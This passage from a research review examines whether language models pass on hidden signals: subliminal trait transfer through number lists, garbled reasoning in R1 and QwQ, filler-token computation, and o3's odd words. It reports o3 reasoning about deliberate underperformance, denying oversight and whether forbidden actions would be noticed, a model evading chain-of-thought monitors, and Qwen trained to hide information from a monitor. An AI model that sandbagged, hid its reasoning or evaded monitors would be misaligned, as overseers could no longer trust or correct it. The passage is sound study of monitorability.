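Even the last row, which stands for 774 students, is well above chance, since random relabelling of the groups gave at most 229 in 95% of cases. A shared starting point is therefore not strictly necessary. This is consistent with the gradient argument, which shows only that a shared start is enough under certain conditions. In Pythia, many of the strongest transfers between models came after training long enough to damage the student's general command of language.

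Where preferences cross between models easily, readable clues often turn out to be involved. In "phantom transfer", the teacher answers ordinary instructions in prose, and a filter removes every reference to, say, the United Kingdom. The preference can pass to other model families, but Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work in which people and language models could often identify it from the text. Likewise, Tang and colleagues ran a version in which students trained on the teacher's probabilities. Removing the names of animals from those probabilities eliminated nearly all the transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. (Unreadable prompts found by search cross between models more easily, but those contain recognisable words.)

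### Numbers that change pictures

Hatami and colleagues repeated the experiment with models that process images. They trained a teacher to choose pictures of one animal, then showed it pictures of coloured shapes. The teacher had to count the shapes and write eight numbers from a range that depended on the count, such as between 25 and 49 for four shapes. They kept only the pictures of shapes for which both this teacher and a neutral teacher followed the rules.

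In the most successful case, the student chose the panda from six animal pictures 40.4% of the time, compared with 30.5% for the neutral teacher's student. Both teachers always wrote their most probable valid numbers. When they sampled randomly instead, the gap shrank from 9.9 points to 1.6, and it varied widely between animals and models.

Amjith and colleagues trained students only on number lists, then tested whether this training affected pictures. They used the language model Qwen3-VL, which is also the text encoder of the image generator Qwen-Image. When the encoder was a student whose teacher preferred cats, the generator drew cats 8.9 percentage points more often for the prompt "My favorite cute creature." Students whose teachers preferred a particular colour had almost no effect on the colours drawn.

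Other teachers were instructed to hate cats. When asked which animal they loved, students of these teachers named a cat in 39% of their answers, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. The teachers had passed on the topic but mostly not their attitude toward it. This pattern did not hold for every trait, since students of teachers that hated the colour crimson rarely named it as their favourite.

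### A trace or a vocabulary

These experiments establish the sensitivity claim in an unusual form, because the lists affect a model mainly when it is trained on them. A model that only reads thousands of the lists cannot identify the favoured animal. The single-number prompts are the exception, because a sentence about loving 23 can directly change the model's next answer.

The number lists support the hidden-feature claim better than any of the garbled prompts do. The filter leaves only digits and separators, so no fragment of "owl" can explain the result, and people do not use the pattern. But a student learns something about one network from the pattern and very little about owls. The number patterns mostly help near-copies of the teacher, whereas the faint textures that Ilyas and colleagues studied were useful to many kinds of classifier.

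The numbers resemble a code in that they depend on the teacher's instruction and the student's answers depend on them. In the statistical sense, this is both signaling and listening. But the student listens only because researchers train it on the lists. The teacher gains nothing when its preference for owls affects its numbers, and none of the experiments indicates that it writes them to be understood. Similarly, a person's handwriting can reveal who wrote a shopping list without being part of the message.

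A vocabulary would need units that keep their meaning between uses and that other speakers could learn. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) tested something close to this without a teacher model. They generated lists of uniformly random numbers from 0 to 999 and estimated how much training on each number would push a model towards naming, for example, the elephant as its favourite animal. Then they trained a new student on the same lists but left out some of the numbers that pushed away from that answer. The student's reported favourite changed, even though nobody had put a preference into the numbers. The numbers that worked best differed between models, even between copies trained the same way from different random starting weights.

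## Garbled reasoning in DeepSeek-R1

The number lists passed on a preference only through training, but a model takes in its own chain of thought as it writes. If a model wrote gibberish in its chain of thought and its answers depended on what the gibberish contained, that would be strong evidence for the code claim. In 2025, a study of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with published weights, seemed to come close to finding this.

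### From benzene to Sibelius

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) gave 14 models hard science questions from the GPQA Diamond test, without the usual multiple-choice options. Ten were reasoning models: R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3-235B and six versions of Claude. The other four included DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek made R1 and R1-Zero.

Jose divided each chain of thought into chunks of about 5,000 characters and had GPT-4o grade them, with higher scores for less legible text. One question was how many products a reaction of bromobenzene can give. R1's reasoning starts in plain English, which scored 1. A chunk that scored 5 has "benz Sibelius" in place of a chemical term. A chunk that scored 8 contains "Mom likes y'all base abstracts" but also "thus answer a 2".

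Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote such passages, mostly late in the chain and more often on harder questions. Their final answers were readable. DeepSeek-V3 almost never produced garbled text, so Jose thought reinforcement learning was the likely cause. This is plausible, because such training doesn't score whether the reasoning is readable. DeepSeek's developers had also found R1-Zero's output hard to read, and gave R1 extra training to correct this. But V3 usually writes far less before it answers, so garbling that tends to appear late in a long text would have little chance to occur.

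### Cutting off QwQ's reasoning

Jose then tested whether QwQ, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, used its garbled passages. He cut each chain of thought at the point where chunks began to score 6 or more, gave QwQ the part before the cut as if it had just written it, and asked for an answer immediately. When he let QwQ continue reasoning instead, it very often wrote at least as much text as he had given it.

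QwQ did much worse with the shortened reasoning. Jose's post reports 36% more incorrect answers, whereas the paper's abstract reports a 53% reduction in accuracy. Both figures could describe the same result, because they are percentages of different things. Suppose, with an invented starting point, that QwQ was right 40% of the time with its full reasoning and wrong 60% of the time. A 53% reduction leaves

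0.47 × 40% ≈ 19% right and 81% wrong

and 81% is about 35% more than 60%. If the post means 36 percentage points, the two figures agree for a starting accuracy of 68%. (Jose's grading also had a category for partially correct answers, which this calculation ignores.)

A commenter on Jose's post objected that the cut removes everything after the first garbled passage, including any sensible reasoning that follows. If QwQ wrote a page of nonsense and then worked out the answer in plain English, it would fail this test even though the nonsense had contributed nothing. Jose repeated the test with chunks of 500 characters and got similar results. Smaller chunks keep more of the readable text just before the garbled passage but still remove everything after it, so they don't answer the objection. An experimenter could measure the effect of stopping early by cutting fully readable chains at the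 same points.

The commenter expected little harm from deleting only the nonsensical words. Jose doubted that a model could find them reliably, since some words look meaningless to anyone who hasn't read other transcripts. Even if the edit were perfect, a model trained to write garble may do worse without it simply because the text looks unfamiliar. Caleb Biddulph, who had written about reasoning text that no longer serves a purpose, described a loan-application model that he believed made no real use of its reasoning. When a colleague made it answer immediately, its performance still fell from 99.5% to 81.3%.

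Biddulph therefore proposed retraining the model on its own chains of thought after deleting the garble or replacing it with dots, while keeping the original answers. If the garble carried no information, the retrained model should do about as well as before. The first commenter was 90% confident that this retraining would lower performance by no more than 3%. Jose expected a larger drop for reasoning as garbled as that of OpenAI's o3, but had not found time to run the experiment.

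His other test avoids the problem of cutting. He had QwQ answer every question 100 times and measured, for each question, the correlation between the legibility of the reasoning and the correctness of the answer. Comparing answers to the same question matters because hard questions produce both more garble and more mistakes. The average correlation was 0.061, and a correlation of that size accounts for less than half a percent of the variation (0.061² ≈ 0.004). The correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others.

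Jose took this as evidence against an efficient private code, because such a code should have made the garbled attempts more successful. The result doesn't rule out a code that works only as well as English. We would also expect it if QwQ had usually reached its answer before the garble began. Another commenter had QwQ answer from complete chains of thought and found that the more illegible ones led to more correct answers, but this effect disappeared once they controlled for the length of the reasoning.

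### The same model on another host

Because R1's weights are public, many companies run it on their own servers and sell access. Jose used it through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to such companies, and a host called Targon handled his R1 questions. The blogger nostalgebraist had often used R1 the same way and nearly always found its reasoning fluent, except on badly configured servers. Those servers produced what nostalgebraist calls "token soup", words that look almost randomly chosen, unlike o3's odd vocabulary.

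nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, therefore ran Jose's code again with another host, Novita. Both runs used the same 100 questions, with three attempts at each and GPT-4o as the grader.

| Host | Mean illegibility | Standard deviation | Correct | Partially correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose) | 4.3 | 2.1 | 36.6% | 23.1% | 40.3% |
| Novita (re-run) | 2.3 | 0.8 | 40.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |

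None of the Novita responses scored above 5. For the three that scored 5, GPT-4o mentioned repetition, unclear phrasing and difficult chemical notation, but not random words.

The accuracy figures suggest that Targon was the host at fault. If Novita had been running a damaged copy of R1 that had lost a useful private language, its answers should have been worse. Instead, Novita gave fewer incorrect answers, especially on questions where Targon's reasoning was garbled. On questions where Targon's average illegibility was 7 or more, 78% of Targon's answers were incorrect, compared with 48% of Novita's. Novita also gave more fully correct answers (40.5%, compared with 36.6% for Targon), but with about 300 responses per host that difference could be chance, so the main evidence is Novita's lower rate of incorrect answers.

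Nobody has identified the fault. Both hosts apparently stored R1's weights at the same reduced precision, and DeepSeek no longer offers R1 through its own service, which would have been the natural standard of comparison. But a small fault could explain much of the pattern that Jose found. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that a faulty server inserts a wrong token once in every 1,000. The probability of getting through a text without one is

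0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005 for a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens

0.999^500 ≈ 0.61 for a final answer of 500 tokens

Almost every chain would then contain errors, while most answers would not. Each wrong token also becomes part of the input for the next, so the text could get worse as it goes on. This simple calculation doesn't explain how the model recovers from the garble when it begins its answer.

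Jose replied that the re-run was "pretty convincing". He accepted that bad hosting had contaminated his results and that the paper therefore lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He had relied on OpenRouter's labels, and said he should have tested which hosts were running the model properly.

He still finds the QwQ tests interesting because he thinks the hosting problem affected that model less, though he isn't confident of this. He also argues that garbled reasoning could help a model more than no reasoning, even if readable reasoning would help most. nostalgebraist agreed that the re-run had not tested this, and claimed only that the gibberish from Targon was no better than the readable reasoning R1 could produce.

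### Legible to whom

The re-run used the same grader for both hosts, so grader bias can hardly explain the difference between them, though it could still distort both sets of scores. Jose reported that GPT-4o had sometimes given high scores to text that was readable but hard to follow. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* (2026) also reports difficulty reproducing R1's garble, as well as inconsistent scores from different grading models. The scores may partly reflect Chinese words, even where these make sense in context.

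In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measure how well a weaker model can finish a task when given part of a stronger model's reasoning, instead of relying on a grader's opinion. Across 84,000 chains of thought from 12 models, the reasoning of the best-performing and the most efficient models helped weaker models least. This could be because strong models skip steps, which would make their reasoning less useful but not gibberish. The test also measures legibility to models rather than to people. Duan and colleagues' garbled maths problems would probably score fairly well on it, since several models could use them.

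### What a row of dots can do

Even if QwQ's garbled text improves its answers, it may do so only by giving the network more steps of computation, in which case a row of dots could have the same effect.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that dots alone can help a model reach the right answer. They trained a small model to decide whether a list contains three numbers whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. The list 01, 10, 73 and 27 does, because the last three numbers give 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. A list of 12 three-digit numbers has 220 possible triples. On such lists, the model was right 66% of the time when it answered directly, which was close to guessing, and 100% of the time when a long row of dots came before the answer.

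The dots are the same for every problem, so as text they carry no information. But the network computes internal vectors at each dot, and later positions can use these vectors. One dot can hold the sum of the first and second numbers, the next dot the sum of the first and third, and so on. The next layer then only has to find another number that completes one of the sums.

The model needed worked solutions to learn this method. When Pfau and colleagues trained it only on problems with dots, it did no better than without dots. It learned to use the dots when they also trained it on worked solutions that listed the sums of pairs, none of which depended on another. When each step depended on earlier ones, the model failed to learn to use the dots in eight of nine runs.

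This limit exists because the network processes all the dots in parallel through the same fixed number of layers, so a result from the last layer at one dot can't reach the first layer at the next. A written word can carry a result back to the first layer, because the model generates the word from the last layer's output and then takes it as input. Dots therefore allow more parallel computation but not a longer series of dependent steps.

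### Counting to 100 before answering

Pfau and colleagues cite earlier tests in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from dots. Newer models do gain, without special training. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) gave 13 models arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations and multiplications of four-digit numbers. The models had to answer immediately, either right after the problem or after the numbers from 1 to 100. The table shows accuracy for six of the models.

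| Model | Arithmetic: direct | Arithmetic: after counting | Multiplication: direct | Multiplication: after counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

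The choice of filler also mattered, and its effect differed between models. Lists of animals or fruits reduced Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication accuracy from about 90% to almost zero, because the model stopped giving short answers. Extra computation can't fully explain the gains from filler. In one setting, Qwen3-235B still benefited when the researchers blocked information in the question from reaching the filler, so the model could not have used the filler to work on the problem.

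*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) gives more direct evidence of such work. It is especially relevant to R1 because one of the two models studied was DeepSeek-V3. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", V3's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% with a long enough row of dots.

They used the logit lens to interpret the internal vectors at the dots. For the sum of two atomic numbers, the first number appeared at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the total just before the answer. When V3 got the sum wrong, the two numbers were usually present but the total was missing. A procedure using only the internal vectors and a language model to interpret them recovered the intermediate values in 82–94% of cases across the tasks and both models.

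To test whether V3 used these vectors, Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions with different facts but the same number to add, and copied the vectors at the dots from the first question into the second. This raised the first question's answer from 96th to 11th among the possible next tokens for the second question, and V3 gave that answer in 13% of cases. The information was therefore in the network's internal state and not in the dots themselves.

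Garbled words could also have served R1 as filler, since the network it came from can compute over meaningless tokens. But they would probably make poor filler. When Brauer and colleagues scrambled the order of the numbers or letters in the filler, accuracy levelled off about ten points lower than with dots or ordinary counting.

### Directions for the wrong maze

Even reasoning that looks like a calculation may help a model without being about the problem it is solving. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a record of a standard search program exploring the maze cell by cell, followed by the path. For a second group of models, the researchers swapped the records between mazes, so that each maze was paired with a record from an unrelated one.

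| Training mazes | Test mazes | Path only | Correct records | Swapped records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Without loops | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Cave-like | Cave-like | – | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Cave-like | A different cave-like type | – | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The models trained on swapped records wrote similar records before each path, and none was a valid search of the maze. The records in their training data were unrelated to the mazes, so nothing in training would have taught the models to encode the path in them. The gain over training on paths alone must come from something else, such as extra computation or general facts about mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. When they swapped only a small share of the records, accuracy fell, and it recovered as the share increased.

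They then rewarded the models for correct paths, much as developers reward reasoning models for correct answers. The cave-trained model with correct records improved from 56.2% to 89.1% on cave-like mazes, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid search fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In this small case, training on answers alone made the written reasoning less meaningful. For the corresponding model for mazes without loops, the share stayed near 98%.

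These results show that improved accuracy is poor evidence that the reasoning means what readers think it means. But the models are small, with a vocabulary of 944 tokens, so the results don't establish that the reasoning of large language models is equally dispensable.

### Looking for a message in ordinary reasoning

Baherwani and colleagues tried to make a model hide information in readable text. They gave Qwen3-235B two school maths problems at once and rewarded it for solving the second. They penalised it if the monitor, GPT-4o, found anything relevant to the second problem in Qwen's reasoning about the first.

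After training, Qwen answered 96.5% of the second problems correctly. When the researchers deleted the reasoning about the first problem, accuracy fell to 94.4%, but putting a single random token in its place restored the lost accuracy completely. Qwen needed some token in that position, but it didn't matter which, so the drop isn't evidence of a hidden message. Jose's truncation test removed text without putting anything in its place, so a drop in accuracy on that test might not be evidence of one either.

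A different reward produced something closer to a code. Qwen earned it for reasoning that led to the right answer but misled an untrained copy of the model. Qwen learned to state the right answer early, write "wait" or "however", and then argue for a wrong one. The trained model gave the first answer, while the untrained copy followed the argument to the wrong one. Training had therefore given an ordinary word a private use. However, the reward directly encouraged this deception, and a person who saw a few examples with the final answers could work out the trick.

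The best experiment on QwQ's garble would combine Biddulph's retraining with the controls from these studies. One copy of QwQ would train on chains with the garble deleted, another on chains with dots in its place, and a third on chains with garble taken from other questions. If all three matched the original, the garble would carry nothing that QwQ needs. If only the copy trained without a replacement did worse, the benefit would come from the extra positions. If the garble were a code, the original garble would beat both the dots and the swapped garble. The difference should be clearest on problems with many dependent steps, where dots are not enough.

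### Reasoning that leaves no text

A model that can do more of its reasoning internally needs to put less of it into tokens, readable or not. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reasoned better without written steps if their base model had lower perplexity, meaning that it predicted text more accurately. Some changes to the architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could instead make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought shows.

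Lower perplexity is a main aim of pretraining, so this ability is likely to grow as models improve. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link and calls on all leading labs to publish their figures.

Reasoning does not support the claim that tokens carry a code people cannot read if its information never passes through the tokens. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, one of its strongest models, could evade monitors of its chain of thought when instructed to, but saw no evidence that it hid coded reasoning in ordinary-looking text.

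## The unusual words in o3's reasoning

The reasoning of o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025, contains odd words. A badly configured server may explain R1's garbled text, but it can't explain these words, because OpenAI runs o3 itself. Users see only summaries of o3's chain of thought, and most of the published passages come from tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether models deceive their developers. These passages contain "disclaim", "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade" in places where English speakers wouldn't expect them.

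### From "watchers" to "marinade"

Some of these uses are easy to understand, and others are hopeless.

| Words from o3's reasoning | What o3 was considering | Possible reading |
|---|---|---|
| "appear plausible to watchers" | Doing a task badly on purpose | People who may check the work |
| "disclaim illusions of oversight" | How ChatGPT answers when asked if it is being tested | Deny being watched |
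| "inspect vantage of conversation" | Whether anyone would notice that it ran forbidden code | The record of the conversation |
| "The final reward of this conversation (makes illusions) may test" | What answer would earn a reward | None for the words in brackets |
| "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade" | Whether others would rely on its tests | None |

*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) includes the passages about "watchers" and "marinade". It also includes one in which o3 repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, writes "Ok I'm going insane", then steps back and finishes the task in fairly plain English.

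The same word can therefore be nearly normal in one place and meaningless in another, so it is hard to say what "disclaim" means in o3's reasoning, or whether it means anything.

### How often the words occur

1a3orn quotes a comparison in which the word "marinade" was 8,344 times as common in o3's reasoning about science questions as in ordinary human text. It was 6,943 times as common in o3's reasoning during tests of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

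These ratios are so large partly because people rarely write "marinade". Suppose, as an invented figure, that the word made up one in a million words of ordinary text. Then o3 would use it about once in every 120 words on science questions. If it made up one in ten million, o3 would use it about once in every 1,200. A few repetitive passages can also account for much of a word's total. In the published reasoning from one test, 100 of the 114 occurrences of "marinade" were in the phrase "they parted disclaim marinade".

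Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI studied how the vocabulary developed in a 2026 post for OpenAI, which compares versions of o3 saved at different points of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They used five test scenarios. In one, o3 privately answers a survey about how much power it would like, then has to give a copy of its answers to a safety board that can refuse it upgrades.

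Early in training, o3 rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and more of the uses referred to something outside the scenario that monitors or grades the model. A "scoreboard" might belong to a game in the scenario or stand for the program that scores o3's answers. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had to read a lot of o3's reasoning themselves to spot these words. They distinguish these words from "disclaim", "illusions" and "overshadows", which sometimes appear when the reasoning breaks down.

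They conclude that the meaning of the terms changed. But o3 also thought more about monitoring as training went on, which could explain part of the shift. In alignment tests, the share of responses in which it remarked that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. A model that always used "watchers" for anyone who watches would then apply the word to its graders more often, without any change in its meaning.

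"Redwood" is a clearer case of a word with an unstable meaning. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation, but in the five scenarios the name came up more often than "OpenAI", usually in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment in general. METR, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, reported that GPT-5 sometimes wrongly attributed its tests to organisations such as Redwood Research. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say the model may not have been mistaken, because it seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. People similarly call any vacuum cleaner a Hoover.

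The notes to *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Schoen, report that the vocabulary grew even faster on science questions than in alignment tests. They also report that the words' meanings change with context and never become fixed. This makes the reasoning hard to interpret. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, the LessWrong version of the OpenAI post, adds that o3's reasoning often fits many mutually exclusive accounts of why it acted as it did.

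### Notes to itself or leftovers of training

1a3orn lists six possible causes of such language, which can also occur together, and what each would lead one to expect.

| Possible cause | How it would work | What one would expect |
|---|---|---|
| A better language | The words let the model think more efficiently | Removing them does a lot of harm |
| Leftovers | Training reinforced them by accident | Removing them does little or no harm |
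| A break from the problem | Filler separates the model from a repetitive line of thought | They come in large blocks, and removing them does some harm |
| Concealment | The model hides its thoughts from people | They are more common when people are likely to be watching |
| Random drift | Nothing holds the wording in place | Penalising them costs nothing |
| Conflicting habits | Two learned routines interfere with each other | They appear on unusual questions and do not increase much in training |

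The word "marinade" was more common on science questions than in tests where o3 had something to hide, which is evidence against concealment. But this is only one word, and the difference is only about 20%. The steep rise during training is evidence against conflicting habits as the main cause.

Leftovers can arise because training doesn't know which part of an attempt led to success. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model tries each question several times. Training then makes every token in the correct attempts a little more likely and every token in the wrong ones a little less. Suppose that four of eight attempts are right, and that "marinade" happens to occur in three right attempts and one wrong one. If each right attempt counts +½ and each wrong one −½, the word receives

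3 × ½ − 1 × ½ = +1

even though it contributed nothing. On other questions chance will push it down, so over many questions these accidents should largely cancel out. They need not cancel if the word tends to accompany something useful. If o3 lapsed into odd words mainly during long attempts, for example, and long attempts succeeded more often, training would reinforce the odd words too.

In a comment on 1a3orn's post, Schoen quotes a Meta report that describes something similar in a coding model. Gibberish usually lowered the reward and became rarer at first, but it could become more common later when some successful attempts happened to contain it.

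The two sides of this debate are closer than they seem. In the same comments, Jose, who had studied the garbled text of R1 and QwQ, suggests that the odd tokens have become slightly useful without being part of the reasoning, perhaps because they give the network extra steps of computation. He expects answers would be somewhat worse without them. Schoen strongly agrees. He has since said that endlessly repeated phrases are almost certainly leftovers, but that some uses of the words certainly are not. His best guess is that many uses resemble the shorthand in a person's private notes.

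Schoen also came to think that the two kinds of oddity arose at different stages of training. In the version of o3 before safety training, words such as "watchers" were common, but the repetition was much rarer. If so, the repetitive passages, which look most like an alien language, came from a later stage than the words that carry some meaning.

Critics of the shorthand view point out that models from other companies have outperformed o3 while reasoning in fairly ordinary English, so o3's unusual vocabulary can't be necessary for good results. Schoen replies that those companies may have trained their models, directly or indirectly, to reason readably. The Cognitive Revolution reports that he regards messy reasoning as a better sign than polished reasoning, which may result from training to look acceptable. That possibility is a reason not to take polished reasoning at face value, but it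 isn't evidence that messy reasoning is more truthful.

Informal tests on o3 have given mixed results. One user asked it to work out the meaning of a string of the unusual words it often uses. It tried counting letters and finding synonyms, then repeated a 14-word phrase made of the same words 14 times in a row, without mentioning the connection. This suggests that o3 can't explain the words, but most people can't explain how they choose between "a" and "the" either. Another user found that o3 ignored "disclaim" and "marinade" in a request for a Sudoku puzzle but reacted to other misplaced words. A third person tried similar prompts and found a much less clear difference between those two words and the others.

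Researchers could test whether these words work as shorthand by replacing "watchers" with "graders" in o3's reasoning, and "vantage" with an unrelated word, then letting o3 continue. If the words do work as shorthand, the first change should have little effect and the second should sometimes change the answer. Nobody seems to have published such a test. Outsiders can't run it without access to o3's reasoning, and Schoen reports that gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has released, does not use this vocabulary.

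"Watchers" is the best candidate for a word that o3 uses to carry information, but it is also the easiest to read. The words that nobody can read are the most likely to be leftovers that carry no information.

### Other scripts in later models

Some of o3's habits also appear in GPT-5. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) reproduces a passage from METR's evaluation in which GPT-5 writes "Ear illusions" and puts stray quotation marks where a reader would expect nouns.

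A different oddity appeared in a coding model released in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives Apollo Research's count of reasoning tokens in non-Latin scripts:

| Model | Share of reasoning tokens | Roughly one token in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.016% | 6,250 |
| GPT-5.2 Robin Alpha | 0.012% | 8,300 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% | 180 |

The share of foreign script was about 34 times as high as in GPT-5. It didn't rise steadily from model to model, since the version of GPT-5.2 had even less than GPT-5.

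Apollo found that the foreign words often made sense as substitutes for English ones. Someone who reads both languages can follow such a sentence, so the substitutions, like the Hungarian "két" in the evil twin about soil, are not a private code. Apollo also found foreign words more often when the reasoning had deteriorated into repetitive loops. A monitor might therefore treat a burst of foreign script as a sign of trouble, even if each word is harmless.

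DeepSeek V3.2's public reasoning suggests where such words may come from. The model occasionally inserts Chinese words, such as the one for "at least", into English reasoning. In one case it used a wrong character with the same pronunciation as the right one. People make this mistake when they type Chinese phonetically, so the model probably learned it from text that people had typed in a hurry.

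### Language drift before reasoning models

Reinforcement learning had made machine language differ from human language long before o3. Sullivan and Koller trace the history to a 2018 experiment by Mordatch and Abbeel, in which simple agents started without language and earned rewards for reaching goals together. The agents invented codes from abstract symbols, with parts that could be combined into larger messages. In 2020, Lazaridou and colleagues started with small language models that already knew some English. As the models played games in which one described an object and another had to pick it out, the meanings of some words shifted.

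In these experiments, a second agent had to be able to use the message, so the agents had a direct reason to develop a shared code. A chain of thought only has to be useful to the model that writes it, and the usual reward depends only on the answer.

Sullivan and Koller wanted to know whether this reward alone can cause drift. For a prompt x, let z be the reasoning and y the answer. They compare P, the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would produce, with the model's distribution π:

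drift(π) = average over x of KL( P(z, y | x) ‖ π(z, y | x) )

Nobody can calculate this in practice, because nobody has the full distribution of human language, but a proof only requires that such a distribution exists.

The definition of drift covers the answer as well as the reasoning, and it measures how improbable human text has become for the model, not how much gibberish the model writes. If a model writes exactly as people do half the time and pure gibberish the other half, every human text is half as probable from the model as from people, so the drift is only ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

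### Three theorems

Sullivan and Koller's first theorem is that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards allows unlimited drift. To prove it, they imagine a model that gives the most likely correct answer after whatever reasoning people would be least likely to write. As they mix more of this model into the original one, the expected reward never falls, but human reasoning becomes less and less probable and the drift grows without limit. The proof shows only that the reward doesn't prevent drift. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that training may not cause it, and cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the original model. Their model of training also leaves out the KL penalty.

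According to the second theorem, the drift has a finite upper bound under supervised training, where the model learns to reproduce examples that include the reasoning. If the model fits these examples at least as well as it did at the start, it can't make them arbitrarily improbable. This bounds the drift because the distribution of examples gives every human text some probability, however small.

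The proof's bound is finite but can still be too large to matter, because it grows with the largest ratio between a text's probability in human writing and its probability in the training examples. If each token of a 100-token solution were twice as likely in human writing as in the training examples, that ratio would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Supervised training can also teach a model bad habits if the examples contain them. According to Schoen, o3's repetitive phrases became common during safety training, which included supervised examples of reasoning.

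The third theorem states that for any limit on drift, some looser limit allows a higher expected reward. Sullivan and Koller draw the most worrying conclusion from this theorem, that it may be impossible to keep reasoning readable without sacrificing performance.

The proof relies on the answers. To maximise the reward, a model has to give the likeliest correct answer every time. People sometimes give other answers, and a model that never gives those has infinite drift by definition. Any limit on drift therefore forces the model to give some wrong answers. A small example shows how little this has to do with the reasoning. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, A and B, that A is correct, and that people choose A with probability 0.6 and B with 0.4. The model writes exactly the same reasoning as people do but chooses A with probability 0.99. Its drift is

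0.6 · ln(0.6 / 0.99) + 0.4 · ln(0.4 / 0.01) ≈ 1.18

If training raises the probability of A to 0.999, the drift becomes

0.6 · ln(0.6 / 0.999) + 0.4 · ln(0.4 / 0.001) ≈ 2.09

The model has become more accurate and its drift has nearly doubled, but its reasoning is word for word the same. By this measure, even the first version, with a drift of 1.18, is further from human language than the model that writes gibberish half the time.

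In general the drift splits into two parts:

drift = drift of the reasoning + drift of the answers, given the reasoning

In Sullivan and Koller's framework, the first part can stay at zero while the reward gets arbitrarily close to its maximum, so the theorem doesn't show that readable reasoning reduces accuracy.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but argue that it still counts as language drift. They say that if a model writes human reasoning on a problem that people usually get wrong, then gives the right answer, it must mean something different by the same words. This is persuasive if the reasoning clearly leads to the wrong answer, but less so if people reason well and then slip, or if the reasoning doesn't settle the answer. For example, someone who writes out the same long division as everyone else but makes fewer mistakes is still using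 the same language.

Their framework also leaves out the best reason to expect a conflict, which is that a real model needs its reasoning to find the answer. If unreadable reasoning helped it more than readable reasoning could, requiring readability would reduce accuracy. Only experiments can show whether this happens, and Sullivan and Koller did not run any to test the third theorem. DeepSeek's developers found that rewarding R1 for keeping to one language slightly reduced its performance, but a ban on mixing English and Chinese restricts a model more than a general requirement to be readable.

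### Three small models and school maths

Their experiment tested a different idea, that drift occurs when a model has to learn something new instead of using skills it already has. They trained small versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen on school maths problems, with five runs of reinforcement learning and five of supervised training for each model.

To measure legibility, they cut each piece of reasoning at ten points, from the beginning to 90% of the way through. Three other small models then guessed which answer the reasoning was heading towards, without seeing the question. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong. In the table, a negative difference means that reinforcement learning made the reasoning less legible than supervised training did.

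| Model | Accuracy before training | After reinforcement learning | After supervised training | Legibility difference, best versions | Legibility difference, similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The first column counts a response as correct if its first or last answer is right, because the untrained models often invented more questions after answering. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after its answer. Llama and Gemma had more to learn, and they were the only models whose reasoning became less legible.

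This fits the hypothesis, but Qwen is the only model on one side of the comparison, and it differs from the others in much more than how new the task was. It was far better at maths from the start, which could also explain why its reasoning stayed clear.

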